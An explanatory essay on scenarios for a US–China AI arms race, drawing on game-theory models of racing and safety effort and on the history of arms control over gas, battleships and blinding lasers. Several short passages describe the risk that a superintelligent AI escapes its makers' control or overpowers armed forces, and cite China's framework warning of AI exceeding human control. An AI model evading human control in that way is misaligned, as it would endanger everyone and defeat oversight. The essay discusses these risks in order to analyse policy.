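# Scenarios for an AI arms race between states: agreed restraint, secret programmes and pressure to act first

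## What an AI arms race is, and the three courses it could take

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up or improve their weapons in response to each other. In an AI arms race, the improvement comes from artificial intelligence. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, although many other armed forces are adopting the technology. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global AI arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. The defence analyst Paul Scharre noted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that both supporters and critics of military AI had come to use the phrase.

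Military AI is any AI that armed forces develop or use, such as software that recognises vehicles in drone footage or tools that help officers plan an operation. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine fly drones that can identify and destroy a target without a person's explicit permission.

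### Two competitions under one name

The phrase "AI race" covers two competitions. One is between armed forces, over AI in weapons and command. A lead in this competition is like a lead in other military technology. One side might have drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link, or a headquarters that finds targets faster. The other competition is to build the most capable general AI, and private companies do most of the work. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026).

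Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. Companies such as OpenAI pursue it openly.

Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than skilled people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and field mice. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that can do AI research could help build their own successors, a process called an intelligence explosion.

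A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Whether such a lead could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent is disputed.

A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage has reason to see a rival's data centre as something like a weapons plant, even if nobody there works on weapons. Commercial competition to build AGI can therefore take on a military meaning. It still needs to be treated separately from competition in AI weapons, because a ban on autonomous weapons would not limit AGI development, and a country can lag in general AI but field excellent drones.

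### The security dilemma, and two ways of striking first

Either competition can begin between states that only want to be safe. Scharre cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed in 1978 that many of the steps a state takes for its own security reduce the security of others. This is called the security dilemma. Heavy cars create a similar problem. A family buys a large car to protect its children in a crash, but that car makes a crash worse for whoever is in a small one. The neighbours then buy large cars too, and everybody has paid more for roughly the protection they started with. Still, Charles Glaser, another political scientist Scharre discusses, argues that a state can sometimes do better by arming even when it knows its rival will respond.

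A frightened state may also act first, and its attack may be pre-emptive or preventive, two terms that people often confuse. A pre-emptive attack answers an attack that seems imminent, as when a man in a bar sees another draw back his fist and hits him before the punch lands. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. For example, the strongest boy in a class might pick a fight with a classmate who has threatened nobody but is growing faster than he is, because he can still win this term.

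Arbel and Tokson write of a "preemptive strike" by a state that sees its rival on the verge of acquiring a superweapon. Strictly, such a strike would be preventive unless the rival was also about to use the weapon. An attacker can have better evidence of an imminent attack, such as missiles on the launch pad, than of next year's balance of power. Preventive deployment is a less violent option in which a state puts a system into use early, often before testing it well, so that a rival does not gain from being first.

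### Three branches

The scenarios start from open competition, in which states build military AI more or less in view of one another. Events could then take any of three courses: agreed restraint, secret programmes or pressure to act first.

| Course | What each state does | What it believes about the other | What would move it to another course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed restraint | Forgoes some AI weapons or uses, and usually accepts some checking | The rival will keep its word, or inspectors will catch it in time | A detected violation, or a breakthrough that makes cheating far more rewarding |
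| Secret programmes | Develops a capability out of sight, whether or not a treaty forbids it | The rival is probably doing the same, or would react badly if it knew | Exposure, which can lead to talks or to an attack |
| Acting first | Deploys a system early, or attacks or sabotages the rival's programme | The rival is about to deploy, or will soon be too strong to stop | A frightening accident or crisis, or proof that the rival is further behind than it seemed |

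Restraint here means a state's decision, alone or by agreement, not to build, deploy or use a capability it could have. Suppose two states have agreed to keep AI from selecting human targets, and one discovers the other's hidden test range. It can demand an inspection, which keeps the agreement in force. It can say nothing and start its own secret programme. If it thinks the rival is only months from a usable weapon, it may deploy whatever it has. The choice probably depends on how much time its leaders think they have.

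A breakthrough can produce the same pressure even if no state has cheated. If one state's AI suddenly begins to improve much faster, its rival has to decide whether their existing agreement still protects it. A crisis leaves every state less time to decide. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would raise the chance of a crisis escalating into war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But after a bad scare, leaders are sometimes more willing to negotiate.

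States can also follow more than one course at once. A government can sign a treaty and still run a covert programme, and two rivals could agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions while competing hard over drones.

### Are states racing at all?

Scharre concludes that states are not in an arms race over AI weapons. He relies on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic pressures. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Wallace took normal growth to be 4 to 5% a year after inflation, whereas in an arms race it is above 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

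Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government put US defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the organisation best able to absorb the technology gains the advantage.

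The figures support Scharre, but spending is an imprecise test for an arms race in software. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the Pentagon's AI budget request as roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, evidently on a narrower count than Bloomberg's. That growth of about 31% a year is fast enough for an arms race, but Wallace's threshold applies to military spending as a whole, and cheap systems could change the course of wars without noticeably raising that total. Scharre still calls the competition a security dilemma, and he worries that belief in a race will lead armed forces to cut corners on testing. Much of this part of the dispute is about the definition of an arms race, since military AI does qualify under the looser one, in which states improve weapons in response to each other.

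The disagreement over general AI is about facts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing towards AGI and that the existing race is between American companies. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. The leadership has not made it a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese counterpart to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Government plans aim instead to spread AI through the economy. In a separate chapter, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

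Transformer's article traces the history of that story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". China's fullest statement of its AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes only a cautious line about exploring paths towards general AI. Beijing also has not brought the country's compute (the chips and processing that AI models run on) under central control, which a serious state-led push would need. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so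 it is better read as more evidence for his case than as a second opinion.

Claims of a race can still be true when the people making them have a motive to exaggerate, and the US government, at least, says it is in one. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Arbel and Tokson also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a range of military systems because the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Both parties use such language. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. US actions have been less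 consistent than this rhetoric, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, dispute Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of China. They argue that China is spreading AI through its economy while also pursuing AGI with state support. It backs several routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired designs and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. This does not necessarily mean China is sprinting, since a state can fund AGI research without expecting AGI soon. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, but they add the qualifier "at any rate in public", which matters because published plans are poor evidence about a covert programme.

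Chinese official writing has also changed. The country's cyberspace regulator included a loss-of-control scenario in its AI safety framework in 2024 and sharpened it in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The third version, of September 2026, contains a warning that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, but adds that the essay contains no call to slow down and that some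 may read it as the journal's own view.

It is unclear whether this makes a race more or less likely. Officials who take an intelligence explosion seriously have a reason to want limits. The day after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". But the same officials have accepted a premise of the American case for racing. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up to feel the risks that worry their American counterparts.

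Suspicion of the other side's motives complicates matters further. In February the state newspaper China Daily argued in *Superintelligence development* (2026) that it was better to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety. When American AI executives proposed in September to moderate the pace, the paper's editorial writers called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's article on China's preparations.

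Arbel and Tokson object to the race metaphor because AI has no finish line. Knowledge also leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Arbel and Tokson grant that AI capable of improving itself might compound a lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to let competitors catch up. More troublingly, they argue that talk of a race can start one, since each side takes the other's investment as proof that the contest is real. Transformer's article gives a small example. The China specialist Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House published its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant at one meeting remarked that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety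 guardrails.

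## Why rival states race when both would prefer not to

Talk of a race can start one because each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, offers two explanations for why states race when both would prefer not to. Racing may benefit a state whatever its rival does, or it may benefit a state only if the rival races too, in which case both keep racing only out of mistrust. Reassurance can stop a race that rests on mistrust, but it does little when a state would gain by racing even if it trusted its rival completely.

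### A race in four numbers

In a simple model, two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets only 1, since both have spent money and run risks without gaining a lead. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The numbers have no unit and stand for how much a government values each outcome overall. The remaining number is what a state gets for racing while its rival holds back.

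| One state's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if a lone racer gets 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if accidents or war cut that to 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two rival states get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by betraying the other. Promises change little, because a state that believed its rival's promise would still gain a point by racing.

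Now suppose that racing alone is likely to cause an accident with a rushed system or provoke a war, which cuts the lone racer's payoff to 2. A state that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back as well, because mutual restraint gives it 3. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can catch a hare alone. Both states holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, known as Nash equilibria, because neither state would gain by changing course alone.

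A state in this position has to estimate the probability, q, that its rival will hold back. The expected payoff is 3q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, for racing, so holding back is better when q is above one half. If q is 60%, the expected payoff is 1.8 for holding back and 1.6 for racing. If q is 40%, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, so the state will race even though it would much rather see nobody race.

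Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the prisoner's dilemma reading in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn against relying much on the numbers in such tables beyond their order. The order determines which game the states are in, but the amount of trust they need depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If falling behind is a calamity worth −8 instead of a disappointment worth 0, the order is unchanged and the game is still a trust dilemma, but a state would have to be 90% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

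### When acceleration pays

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the same choice with four variables. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects precautions, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. The winner receives A, and the other receives B, the gain from adopting AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

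If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That extra chance, 0.5 − x, is worth the difference between first and second place, and the country has to set c against it. Acceleration therefore pays when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, the country will bear c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too and restore an even chance. Mutual acceleration is therefore stable in this model, however large c is. When c is large, there is also a second, better stable outcome in which both hold back.

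Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the left side of the condition is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If c is 1, each country would get 6 at the baseline but could get 7 by accelerating alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and get 5 each. If c is 3, accelerating alone brings 5 instead of 6, so a country holds back if it trusts its rival to do the same. It needs to think the probability of its rival holding back is at least the left side of the condition divided by c, which is two-thirds here and would be a quarter if c were 8.

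Several things could shift the result. If latecomers can copy the winner quickly, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's first reasoning model, B is close to A and there is less to race for. If cutting corners adds little speed, x is close to one half. Abraham and colleagues also point out that small accidents might set off a public backlash and slow the country that had hurried. The result also depends on their strong assumption that c is fixed. If the danger added by a second racer outweighed the benefit of catching up, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that had accelerated.

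AGI is unlikely to follow from a single decision, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. Until then, both countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. In the case above, where c is 1, racing alone gains a country one point. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, racing alone stops being worthwhile once steady development earns about 0.11 points more per round. If the chance is 50%, steady development has to earn one point more.

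Countries can also restrain each other by threatening to retaliate. Each holds back as long as the other does, and accelerates permanently once it sees a breach. This works only if they can detect a breach, which requires inspections that have drawbacks of their own, and if enough time remains for the retaliation to hurt. Restraint therefore weakens when countries believe AGI is close, even if their views of the dangers haven't changed.

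Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both sides choose sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repetition probably helps in the earlier model because the worst a rival can do there between rounds is speed up.

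In his last extension, Root lets the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate, and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI. A risk that looks tolerable for one year may become intolerable over a decade. For example, a 3% yearly chance of disaster comes to about 26% over ten years.

### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of the case for racing but argues that they make a race too dangerous to want.

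The first premise is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whichever state developed it first. This requires sudden progress, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual lead. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a state that could still destroy Washington or Beijing would not be defenceless.

The second premise is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

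Katzke and Futerman argue from these premises that a race could lead to war. A state that expects superintelligence to be decisive will see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and may attack the data centres before the work is finished. They consider three reasons it might not attack. It might not grasp what is at stake, but then it is not racing and the rival has nobody to beat. It might not know about the project, but a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to keep secret. Or it might expect to win, but then the race is close and leaves no time for caution. Espionage makes matters worse, because a state that can steal the research will keep up, and it has more reason to attack if it cannot.

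A state that succeeds in building superintelligence could still lose control of it, and an AI that can defeat a superpower's armed forces would then be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else. The sudden progress that the first premise requires leaves little time to work out how to keep control. Even if the state does keep control, the few people directing the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an American victory could end American democracy.

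They conclude that each state would rather nobody raced, and will race only if it believes the other will. They add that the trust required falls as mutual racing becomes worse compared with mutual restraint, so even far from perfect inspection could suffice. The arithmetic partly supports this. In the trust dilemma above, cutting the payoff of a mutual race from 1 to 0.2 lowers the trust required from 50% to about 17%.

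But a decisive advantage also makes it much worse to hold back alone, so restraint requires more trust, as in the −8 example. The argument is strongest if a mutual race is almost as bad as losing one. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case with the opposite result. An American government on the brink of superintelligence sees a 10% risk of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it puts survival first, it will go ahead.

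The weakest part of the argument is the premise that states are informed and rational. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe how the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had 4, while it had 40. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Fear of a German atomic bomb had also driven the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

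False beliefs of this kind are enough to start a race in a trust dilemma. Sam Altman's story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is a possible example from AI.

The people who run a state also have aims of their own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, note that an American ruling party is trying to stay in power on a four-year cycle, which can lead to policies that don't serve the country's long-term interest. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could trust each other if each showed that it was reliably rational. An elected government would find that hard to show, since it cannot vouch for its successor.

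Katzke and Futerman can reply that the case for racing depends on the same premise. That is a fair criticism of the case, but it doesn't settle whether states could stop a race that began by mistake.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) found that better information can increase the danger, even though it seems the obvious remedy for mistaken fears.

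In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety effort between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety effort is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster.

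A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these results:

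| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing puts its chance of winning at one half. Cutting safety a little makes it slightly more likely to win, but half the time it would have won anyway and has only made its own AI more dangerous. With these numbers the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams take every precaution.

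A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety effort at half that capability. Weak teams skimp on safety to improve their chance of winning, which strong teams have less need to do. Disaster becomes likely when both teams happen to be weak, because one of them still wins after taking few precautions.

Once both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety effort depends on the size of its lead. A team that leads by 1 or more can take every precaution and still win. A team that leads by only 0.2 cuts its safety effort to 0.2, which is just low enough that the other team gains nothing by taking even fewer precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

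Enmity and the number of teams also affect the chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the 33% to 19% and the 42% to 23%. Going from two teams to five raises the chance from 0 to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The result about information also has exceptions. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

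### What later models changed

In that model, the state with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues add through a variable they call decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, a 65% chance when it is 6, and a 99% chance when it is 50.

Luck usually makes a race safer because a state gains less by cutting corners. It can also reverse the finding that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In an example with strong enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness, the degree to which a lead determines who wins, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close have less reason to panic when a small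 lead does little to decide the outcome.

The early history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they were working in secret and in a hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. If AI progress follows predictably from each side's compute, an AI race may be among the more dangerous ones.

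*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. It finds that a state modestly behind a bitter enemy can be more dangerous than two states running level. An ice hockey team that is one goal down with a minute left will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. It would have no need to do so if the score were level, and no hope of winning if it were six goals down. A capable state that is falling behind has the same reason to gamble on a technology it does not yet understand, and it becomes more careful if it catches up.

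*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this, as players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 points each, compared with 68 each if both always chose the unsafe option and nothing went wrong. Choosing the unsafe option therefore left both worse off on average once the risk of losing everything passed about 13%. The result suggests that people feel the pressure the theory describes, although a laboratory game is very different from a government making national policy.

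*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that partial improvements from safety research can do less good than expected, or even raise the overall risk. A state whose most powerful system has become somewhat safer may deploy it when it would otherwise have waited.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike and end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome, and if it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, both are stable, much as in a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

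In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a competitor that can hide its progress for a time can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Secrecy has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, where each team decides once, so information can only tell it how hard it needs to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a competitor can also use information to answer a breach before it has lost too much ground, which is closer to the position of two governments watching each other's data centres.

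However, watching a rival's progress does not reveal whether it will ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider a competitor whose rival may be irrational and race for ever. Stopping while such a rival continues is worse than racing on, so even a cautious competitor has a reason to keep going a little longer.

### Payoffs nobody has measured

These models show which quantities matter but not how large they are, and modest changes in those quantities can greatly change the result. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0, and two equally capable states are fairly sure that capability will decide the race. Under the formulas, a mutual pause is then stable if both states rate catastrophe at about −1.6 or worse. Each would pause regardless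 of what its rival did only if it rated catastrophe at about −8.9 or worse.

If the risk is 5% instead, and racing gives a correspondingly smaller head start, the threshold for a mutual pause falls from −1.6 to −2.9. If the risk stays at 15% but a safe defeat is worth 0.3, because some benefits reach the loser, the threshold rises to −0.8.

The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, which covered more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Such surveys measure what researchers expect, but provide little evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe, or how much risk those leaders would accept to avoid defeat.

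Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. But signing a declaration requires little of a government. Pete Hegseth, who said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, in effect judges c to be small, while warnings from China's cyberspace regulator suggest that it is large.

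Researchers even disagree about whether acceleration is harmful on balance. A negative c would make a race good for everybody, but Abraham and colleagues consider a negative value implausible. Sarah Kreps argues, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

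The RAND model also assumes that both countries make the same estimates. Suppose the value of getting ahead is again 2, but Washington puts c at 1 and Beijing puts it at 3. Washington will then accelerate whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but it can see that Washington will not, so it accelerates too. More trust would not help, because Beijing is right about what Washington will do.

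## When states have given up a weapon, and when the agreement broke

Rival states have sometimes done without a weapon they were able to build, even during a war. Scharre and Megan Lamberth survey attempts at such restraint, going back to ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They find that states usually compete in weapons without any limit, written or unwritten. But the exceptions have enough in common to suggest what makes restraint possible.

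### What makes restraint hold

Scharre and Lamberth divide the conditions for arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want a limit. A government weighs a weapon's military value against what Scharre and Lamberth call its horribleness, which includes cruel wounds, indiscriminate killing and the danger of destabilising a crisis. It must also weigh its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to deny it to rivals.

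Feasibility is whether a limit that states want can last. The limit has to be clear, and armed forces have to be able to stay within it. States also need verification, meaning a way to gather and judge evidence that others are keeping the agreement. Satellites and spies can sometimes provide that evidence without inspectors. An agreement also has a better chance if it needs fewer states to take part.

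A state that breaks an agreement usually has more to fear from its enemy's retaliation than from a court. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped states agree on the rules, but whether an agreement was legally binding otherwise mattered little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal agreements.

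Legal scholars have drawn up similar lists. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, identifies eight traits of successful bans. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot be aimed at soldiers alone, works poorly or has a substitute, and if the ban itself is clear and narrow, builds on an earlier rule, has public support and attracts the states that matter. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applies six criteria: the weapon's effectiveness, novelty and notoriety, how widely armed forces have deployed it, whether military medicine can treat the wounds it causes, and how far it disrupts the existing order. Both scholars give great weight to effectiveness. They give less guidance on when to seek a ban, because a ban is easier to accept before armies depend on a weapon, but at that stage nobody knows what the weapon can do.

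### Poison gas

In 1899, at a conference in The Hague, European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such shells, so Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval delegate, objected that nobody could show they were inhumane.

The agreement failed within a year of the outbreak of the First World War. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, to little effect. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant in October. In January it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions, but the cold made them useless. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the Allied lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles,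 and it had used canisters. Britain released chlorine too a few months later. By the end of the war the two sides had fired about 66 million gas shells.

The ban's narrow wording left a loophole, but better wording might not have prevented the use of gas. Both sides were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and gas offered a possible way to do it. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have made that fear worse. Gas killed around 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

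States banned the use of gas again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but several declared that they would no longer consider themselves bound by it if an enemy broke it. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each entered the Second World War with tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet they hardly used gas on the battlefield. They now knew that gas would not win the war and that the enemy would retaliate with it. Japan did use gas in China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

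Restraint over bombing cities collapsed in the same war. Britain and Germany at first tried to limit their attacks on each other to military targets. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a line without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The limit on bombing raised the same kind of questions, and bombers were too inaccurate to hit only military targets. Governments could keep gas in depots under central control, so a lost pilot was unlikely to start a gas war.

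Rules for submarines failed for a similar reason. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. A surfaced submarine was an easy target for any merchant ship with a gun, and it had no room for the merchant crew. Germany tried to follow the rules early in both world wars and gave up each time.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited a weapon that every signatory valued highly. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the total tonnage of their battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers, and to limit the size of the ships and their guns. For every 100,000 tons of battleships that Britain or the United States had, Japan could have 60,000 and France and Italy 35,000 each. They wanted to avoid a ruinously expensive race that would leave them all in much the same position.

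It helped that the treaty needed only five signatures and that its limits could be stated clearly in tonnage. It had no inspectors, perhaps because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

The treaty did not cap the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so navies competed in those instead and began building cruisers up to the permitted size of 10,000 tons. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the numbers of these ships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 succeeded, but by then Japan had long resented its smaller share. Japan walked out of the next talks, which had opened in 1935, and let the limits lapse at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty with an "escalator clause" that raised their limits if Japan stayed out.

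The limits lasted 14 years, a fair result for a weapon at the centre of naval power. They ended because Japan no longer accepted its rank under them. Japan left openly, so better inspection would not have helped.

### Blinding lasers

By the 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and the same technology could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland, with the International Committee of the Red Cross, had proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, but many governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross published a pamphlet comparing them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. In early 1995 two types of blinding laser went on sale, which made the danger harder to dismiss. The Pentagon cancelled its research programme, and later that year states added a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN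 treaty whose members decide by consensus.

The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and they do not break the ban if a laser meant for another purpose happens to blind someone. The ban depends on a weapon's purpose rather than its power or range, so progress in laser technology has not made it obsolete.

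Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) is a reply to campaigners who cite the laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons. She calls it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, with no recorded violation, but attributes this to how little states gave up. They understood what the lasers would do, and lasers that blind only temporarily could often do the same job. Neither is true of autonomous weapons, which can react faster than a person or go where a person would die.

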